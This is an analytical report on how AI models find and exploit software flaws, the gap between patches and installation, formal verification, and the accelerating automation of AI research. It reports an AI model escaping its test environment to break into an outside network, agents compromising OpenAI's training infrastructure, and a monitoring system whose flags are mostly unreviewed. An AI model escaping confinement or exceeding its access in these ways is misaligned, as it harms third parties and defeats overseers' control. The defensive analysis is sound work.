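The progress that lets AI prove programs correct also lets it find their flaws. Governments can negotiate over when to install verified monitoring hardware, but nobody can negotiate a schedule with people who break into computers. Who benefits first from a new AI ability depends on how soon attackers use it and how soon a fix, or a version with a proof, is running on real machines.

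Project Glasswing has produced an unusually detailed public record of defenders' work. Under the project, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access in April 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse. It wanted its partners to fix important software before similar models became common.

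### Finding flaws faster than people can check them

Within about a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned open-source projects with the model and found 23,019 candidate flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious (high or critical severity). By May 22, experts had checked 1,752 of these 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 were serious.

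The unchecked candidates may be less reliable than the checked ones. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a warning from the security company Echo that the reviewers probably did not get a random sample. The model also tends to overstate severity. Among 27 flaws with entries in the public register of vulnerabilities, it had rated eight as critical, but only one kept that rating under independent scoring. It described another flaw as letting an attacker take control of other users' workflows, but the maintainers rated it low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Severity often depends on how people set up a program, which is hard to tell from its source code.

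### 5,087 reports and 629 fixes

A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) tracks what happened next. The table compares its November figures with May figures from Help Net Security.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
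| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May. But the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. In the 164 days between the two counts, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

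The backlog looks somewhat worse than it is. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside review, so some may be false alarms. Others were only days old, and Anthropic does not hear about every fix. But "patched" means only that the maintainers have released a fix, which users may not have installed.

Outsiders can check only part of this record so far. Anthropic also publishes a ledger of 7,349 findings. Each entry begins as a date and a hash, a code computed from the details of the flaw. Anthropic adds the name of the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure window closes. Anyone can then use the hash to confirm that the details have not changed.

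The main shortage is of people to fix the flaws. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average leaves out flaws still waiting for a patch, and as of May maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 serious flaws.

Large companies have struggled too. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers meeting in mid-May as the company rushed to fix what the model had found. Still, organizations that repair their own code can move quickly. Customers of Anthropic's scanning tool used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says open-source fixes are slower because they usually depend on volunteers, who have to coordinate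 with whoever reported the flaw.

### From a flaw to a working attack

An attacker who knows about a flaw still has to write an exploit, a program or input that uses the flaw to gain control of a system. Anthropic tested this skill on 50 known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript programs in web pages, giving each model five attempts at each flaw. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit in 181 of its 250 attempts and partly succeeded in another 29, gaining control of some of the processor's registers. Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had succeeded only twice.

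The test left out much of a real attack. Every attempt started from a known crash, and the test version of the browser lacked the sandbox that normally confines the code in web pages. Because each flaw appeared in five attempts, the 181 successes could involve as few as 37 different flaws.

Later tests restored some of these obstacles. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, an academic benchmark built from 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The engine keeps web page data in an isolated area of memory, and a complete exploit has to break out of it. Mythos Preview broke out and ran code of its choice, which is comparable to taking over a browser tab, for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so for any of them under the same conditions.

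By October an unreleased Anthropic model had built complete attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five chains of exploits. One runs an attacker's code through Chrome after a single click, and another runs it on a Linux machine without any action by the user. The limits of the Firefox test are therefore no longer a good guide to what the best models can do.

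### How a fix gives the flaw away

When developers publish a fix, they also show attackers where the flaw was, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what the change was for. This used to take specialists weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited.

In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 18 published fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. The model wrote its first working exploit in under an hour and had eight after about 12 hours. The median fix was published 19 days before the release that delivered it to users. Fixes reach users faster in Firefox than in most software because Firefox downloads its updates automatically. As in the earlier test, the exploits attacked the engine alone and did not have to escape the browser's sandbox.

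Keeping the source code secret makes it harder for attackers to turn patches into exploits but does not prevent it. Xiao and colleagues also gave the model 21 Windows patches as compiled programs, without source code. It built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the system, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft had described exploitation as unlikely or less likely for 14 of the 21 flaws, yet the model could crash Windows with 13 of them. Companies may have to stop using such ratings to decide which patches can wait.

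Attackers can now do some of this with models that anybody can download. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, and a victim would have needed to click only once. More than 200 million people use Firefox, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

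Formal verification does not avoid this problem, because patches for the bugs that proof attempts expose give attackers the same clues.

### What a head start of six months allows

Developers of closed models can limit who uses them and for what, so defenders have a head start until an open-weight model catches up. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated the length of this head start for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. They found that GLM 5.3, then the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

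The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts these models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), also from AISI, compares the two models on three simulated networks. Kimi's developer published the model's weights in November, five months after Claude Mythos 5 appeared. AISI points out that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the model once it is released.

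The following times, some from earlier cases, show what fits into such a period:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview turns a published Firefox fix into its first exploit | Under 1 hour |
| A Windows update reaches 90% of a well-managed fleet | 7 days |
| Windows forces the remaining computers in that fleet to restart | 11 days |
| Claude translates Bun into Rust | 11 days |
| Maintainers patch a serious flaw, on average | 2 weeks |
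| A public Firefox fix reaches users, at the median | 19 days |
| AI agents verify Signal's protocol code | 4 weeks |
| AI agents verify the xv6 kernel | 102 days |
| Open-weight models catch up in cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Old AI chips become useless for the most advanced AI | 2.7–3.9 years |

Suppose a new model finds a serious flaw in Windows on its first day, and Microsoft takes the average of two weeks to write a patch. Microsoft releases most patches once a month, so this one might wait up to five more weeks. After another 11 days, the last computers in a well-managed fleet restart. The whole process takes up to about two months, which leaves at least four before an open-weight model of the same ability appears.

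Six months, then, is enough time to patch a single flaw, or even to complete a proof about a small kernel, but the number of flaws is a problem. Counting from Glasswing's launch in April, a head start of six to seven months ended in October or November. On November 2, about 88% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch, and people had not reviewed most of the candidate flaws.

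The head start also protects less than its length suggests. Once a fix is public, an attacker can exploit the flaw with a model too weak to have found it. Attackers also use closed models, despite their safeguards. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* mentions that attackers used Claude and GPT models in an attempted intrusion into the water system of Monterrey, a Mexican metropolitan area of more than five million people.

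### What attackers have done so far

Several known attacks have involved AI. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by a consultancy that works in cyber defence, lists three:

- In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself.
- In July 2026 a model escaped from its test environment, using flaws it had discovered on its own, and broke into another organization's live network. This became known as the Hugging Face incident.
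- In August 2026 suspected Chinese state hackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organizations in another Asian country.

The July case is fundamentally different because the model chose the target without an attacker's instructions. Restricting who can use a model does not prevent the model itself from breaking into a system during a test.

So many critical flaws came to light in October, including some in PHP and GitLab, that people began to call it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes an exponential rise in known vulnerabilities and writes that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialize. He adds that the strain on emergency responders could also be a sign of the system working. News of a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance broke late that month. Lambert does not consider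 it a good indicator of new harm from software flaws, because the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of hacks.

### Why defence could win in the end

Galois, which develops formal verification tools and so has an interest in the question, argues that defenders will lose a race to find flaws because they have to find them all, while attackers need only one good one. A proof helps defenders because it eliminates a whole class of flaws at once, which Galois calls "the last patch you need".

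A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws. The defender finds and fixes each one with probability 90%, and an attacker finds each one with probability 10%. The chance that a particular flaw survives and the attacker finds it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the flaws are independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one surviving flaw is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

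If 90 of the 100 flaws are memory errors and a proof rules those out, ten flaws remain and the attacker's chance falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. To get the same result by searching, the defender would have to find 99% of the 100 flaws instead of 90%.

Assuming that attackers and defenders find flaws independently is pessimistic for defenders. Two people who use the same model will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searches first leaves fewer for the attacker. Glasswing is based on this reasoning, and results from Firefox offer some support for it. Mozilla used Mythos Preview and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Software contains a limited number of flaws, and Lambert expects the rise in known vulnerabilities to level off, though only after a long time.

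However, a search removes only the flaws that current models can find, and each new model may find some that the last one missed. In a set of 21 old bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered one from the source code, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*). A developer who had scanned the code with Mythos 5 and stopped there would have been exposed again a few months later. A proof that no input can make a program write outside its memory would still hold against a more capable attacker, unless the trusted base contains an error.

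### Flaws that crash nothing

Those 21 bugs come from a study that Anthropic published on December 2, 2026. They are logic bugs, which the no-crash proofs for the 123 libraries do not rule out.

The researchers took bugs that developers had already fixed in four widely used programs for databases, compression and images. They gave Mythos 5 the code from before the fix and asked for inputs that would trigger the bug. An input counted if the fixed and unfixed versions gave different results. In half of the trials the researchers also told the model which rule the program broke. They compared four methods:

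- In agentic code review, the model reads the code and tests its suspicions.
- In an informal correctness proof, it argues in the manner of a mathematician that the code is right, and looks for the step that fails.
- In symbolic execution, a tool runs the program with unknowns in place of actual values and works out which inputs would break a rule.
- In fuzzing, the model helps to set up a conventional fuzzer.

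| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 (the tool itself confirmed 2) |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Giving the model the rule made far more difference than choosing between the two best methods. Such a rule is a small specification, so this result fits the evidence from AI-written specifications that models reason well about a stated requirement and that much of the difficulty is knowing what to require. Twenty-one bugs are a small sample, and the newer models had memorised some of them in training, so the trend across models probably overstates the improvement a little.

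The researchers also found new bugs, including three for which a theorem that the program never crashes would not have helped. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) describes a flaw in a macOS program that works for Finder with full system privileges. Any local user could make the program change the owner of system files and then take control of the computer. The program did not crash or corrupt memory, so Apple's hardware protections for memory did not stop the attack.

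Another flaw was in the eBPF verifier, the part of Linux that checks small programs before they may run inside the operating system. The verifier relied on the rule that a certain address is never zero, but it applied the rule even when a program compared only the lower 32 bits, which can all be zero in a nonzero address such as 2³². It had therefore been letting through an unsafe memory access since 2020. A proof that the verifier never crashes would have been valid all that time, but would not have ruled out this flaw. Antipov counts more than a hundred cases in which the verifier accepts something it should reject.

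The third was in Caliptra, one of the open-source designs researchers have suggested for monitoring AI chips. An attacker could replace the firmware after Caliptra checked it but before the chip loaded it. A theorem that the check accepts only properly signed firmware would still have been true, but the check never examined the replacement.

Formal verification could rule out all three, but each would need its own specification. The one for eBPF is fairly short, requiring only that the verifier never accept a program that can access memory it should not. For the macOS program, somebody would have to state which users may change which files, and the proof would not cover any kind of file they left out. Attackers need only one rule that the program breaks, not a complete list, and they can use a model to guess at rules until they find one.

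The study found 316 bugs besides the original 21. Developers already knew about 189 of them, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127, which adds to the maintainers' queue.

### Why attackers gain first

Even a perfect proof protects only the machines that run the proved version. If a company has 1,000 computers and updates 99% of them, ten are still vulnerable, and an attacker may need only one to get inside. Old versions can stay in use for years after a better one exists, as the history of seL4 suggests on a larger scale.

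Industrial control systems, medical devices and household gadgets are in the worst position. Xiao and colleagues point out that many have fixed maintenance dates or firmware that only the manufacturer can change. The cost of writing an exploit used to give their owners some protection, since few attackers would spend weeks of expert work on an obscure device. That protection is disappearing now that an exploit costs a few thousand dollars or less.

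Defenders also have advantages. They can search their code for flaws before releasing it, while attackers have to wait for the finished product. They can also shorten the delays, as Mozilla did by moving its smaller updates from about monthly to about weekly. Companies with their own engineers and automatic updates can probably keep up with open-weight models, and may already be safer than they were before Glasswing.

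For everyone else, the evidence suggests that attackers will have the advantage over the next year or two. Exploits take hours to write, open-weight models trail the best closed models by months, and maintainers are falling further behind on patches. Anthropic considers the standard defences against cyberattacks insufficient and presents formal verification as a remedy. AI has made proofs quick enough to produce for this, but most software in use has no proof, and a proved version would still go through the same slow review and installation as any other update.

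Proofs would help most where updates are rare. A hospital that can update its infusion pumps only once a year leaves them exposed to each newly discovered memory error for up to a year. A single update to firmware proven free of memory errors would remove them all. But firmware is among the hardest software to verify, because each proof needs a formal model of the device's hardware.

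## The pace of automated AI research

The models that find and fix software flaws also help AI companies build their next models. If AI comes to do most AI research, systems far more capable than today's could arrive within a few years. A proof about a sandbox or monitoring chip will help with those systems only if people have installed the verified version by then.

### Task length as a measure of ability

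METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. "Length" means the time a skilled person needs, however long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve of the form

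p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, p is one half. If k were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 7 hours.

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of METR's tasks. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in METR's original data for 2019 to 2025.

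The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The human times are especially doubtful for long tasks, because when METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

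METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is closer to these tasks than to fixing a program, so time horizons alone probably overstate how near AI is to doing research by itself.

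### Measurements inside the companies

OpenAI has measured how often its agents complete tasks delegated by its researchers without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

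An earlier analysis in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so some of the improvement may come from better choices. Success depends heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models.

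A 46% success rate on tasks of about three hours implies a time horizon of a little under three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Much of the gap is probably because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while researchers' requests often require knowledge of the project.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses this gap to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the horizon in Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. An 80% standard is strict for real requests, because no agent can meet it if a quarter of the requests are impossible or too vague. Still, Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat METR's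 27 hours as the length of research project that a company can hand over to an agent.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic measured how much of its research Claude leads. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents for July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Outside checks of the ratings would be valuable because Anthropic used its own model to grade that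 model's contribution.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). It had access to Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training data and forecasts, and interviewed staff. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. The result surprised some experts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

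Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence for this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. There was also no comparison group, so some of the acceleration could have other causes, such as reinforcement learning working unusually well.

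### Forecasts of full automation

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. In September it announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October results suggest that this intern is still unreliable.

Some forecasts show even faster progress. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's index, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The researcher Ege Erdil expects this to take much longer.

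The pace of automated AI research depends partly on how much abundant AI labour can speed up research when experiments still need scarce computing power. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest versions of this limit, but that computing power could still become a bottleneck later. Davidson therefore expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but thinks that even then an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, is far from inevitable.

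### If installation takes two years

Suppose verified software takes two years to reach the machines that need it. At one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons double 24/3.6, or about 6.7, times in those two years. That multiplies them by about 100, so a horizon of 27 hours becomes about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The same calculation for two other periods, and for METR's older doubling time, gives:

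| What takes the time | Period | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying the xv6 kernel | 102 days | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| Installing verified software, as supposed here | 2 years | 100 times | 11 times |
| Putting monitoring hardware on AI chips and waiting for old chips to become useless, at the fastest | 3.7 years | 5,200 times | 81 times |

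These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The two-year period is an assumption, and nobody knows whether the trend will continue. An error of up to 10% in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the two-year factor between about 67 and 170. The 5,200 in the last row would mean tasks that take a person about 70 working years, too long for anyone to time.

A hundredfold longer time horizon also does not make a model a hundred times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Research would not go a hundred times as fast either, because it involves judgement and experiments that these tasks mostly leave out.

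The comparison shows that installation matters far more than proof. AI agents verified xv6 in less than one doubling time, while installing verified software could take several. If companies started installing it in December 2026 and took two years, they would finish nine months after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. If full automation of AI research came only in 2040, they would finish more than a decade before it.

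### Whether verification can keep up

Reinforcement learning on code and proofs improves both the agents that verify software and the agents that do AI research, but verification gets a head start in writing proofs. A kernel can check every proof, while no automatic check can determine whether a research idea is worth pursuing. OpenAI's September report found that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, and researchers interviewed for its November update still criticized the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's successor.

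This head start is less useful than it looks, because deciding what a specification should require also takes judgement. By the time models are good at that, they may be good at choosing research directions too.

Differences in adoption speed are a stronger reason for pessimism. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day the model finishes training. The median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, but used over $600 worth a day at list prices by mid-August and $2,400 worth a day in October. Verified software, by contrast, has to pass through maintainers, manufacturers and owners, many of whom take years to adopt it even when the proof is free.

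The companies' own systems are an exception. OpenAI owns the sandboxes in which it trains its agents, so it can replace them without an outside maintainer's consent. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with extra restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened these defences. The new restrictions were not formally verified, but the episode shows that a company can change its infrastructure within weeks when it considers the danger serious. Verified confinement inside AI companies is therefore much more likely to be ready in time than verified software elsewhere.

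Automated researchers could also do the verification. OpenAI writes that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, and that capable, aligned systems could help secure critical infrastructure. Proof-writing is unusually safe to delegate because the proof assistant's kernel checks the result. It is also cheap. The agent subscriptions for the whole xv6 project cost less than $3,000, not much more than the median OpenAI researcher's agents use in a day. This comparison somewhat understates the proof's relative cost, since subscriptions usually cost less than list prices, but money is clearly not the main constraint.

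The scarcer resource is people to review specifications and put the results to use. Human attention is already stretched inside AI companies. At Anthropic, for example, a monitoring system flags about 100,000 agent conversations a week for further checks, and people review only about 50. More agents would also produce more specifications to review. Someone has to assign the agents to this work, which competes with improving the next model. Companies have done so on a small scale, as when five specialists directed the Signal proofs for four weeks, but automated research does not by itself make them do so on a large scale.

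### What a delay could buy

A slower pace of AI development would give verification more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, proposed legislation and described Anthropic's voluntary measures. The company had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Amodei reports that no incident prompted the delay, and calls it very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

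Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a much lower estimate of the pause's effect. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, modelled the pause and found that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The delay is probably so short because other research continues during the pause, so the postponed training run can start with better methods.

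OpenAI's experience supports this explanation. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if it stayed in force throughout. Two months is enough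 time for a project like the Signal proofs, but not for one like xv6, let alone for installing verified software across the economy.

The six-week pause could still help more than a delay of two or three days suggests, because Anthropic could use the time to secure its systems before the next model's training begins. A verified component would be useful for that even if the model arrived almost on schedule.

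Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is far shorter than that, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. A slowdown lasting years would leave time to replace old chips and install verified monitoring hardware, but governments would have to start the agreement before that hardware was ready to enforce it.
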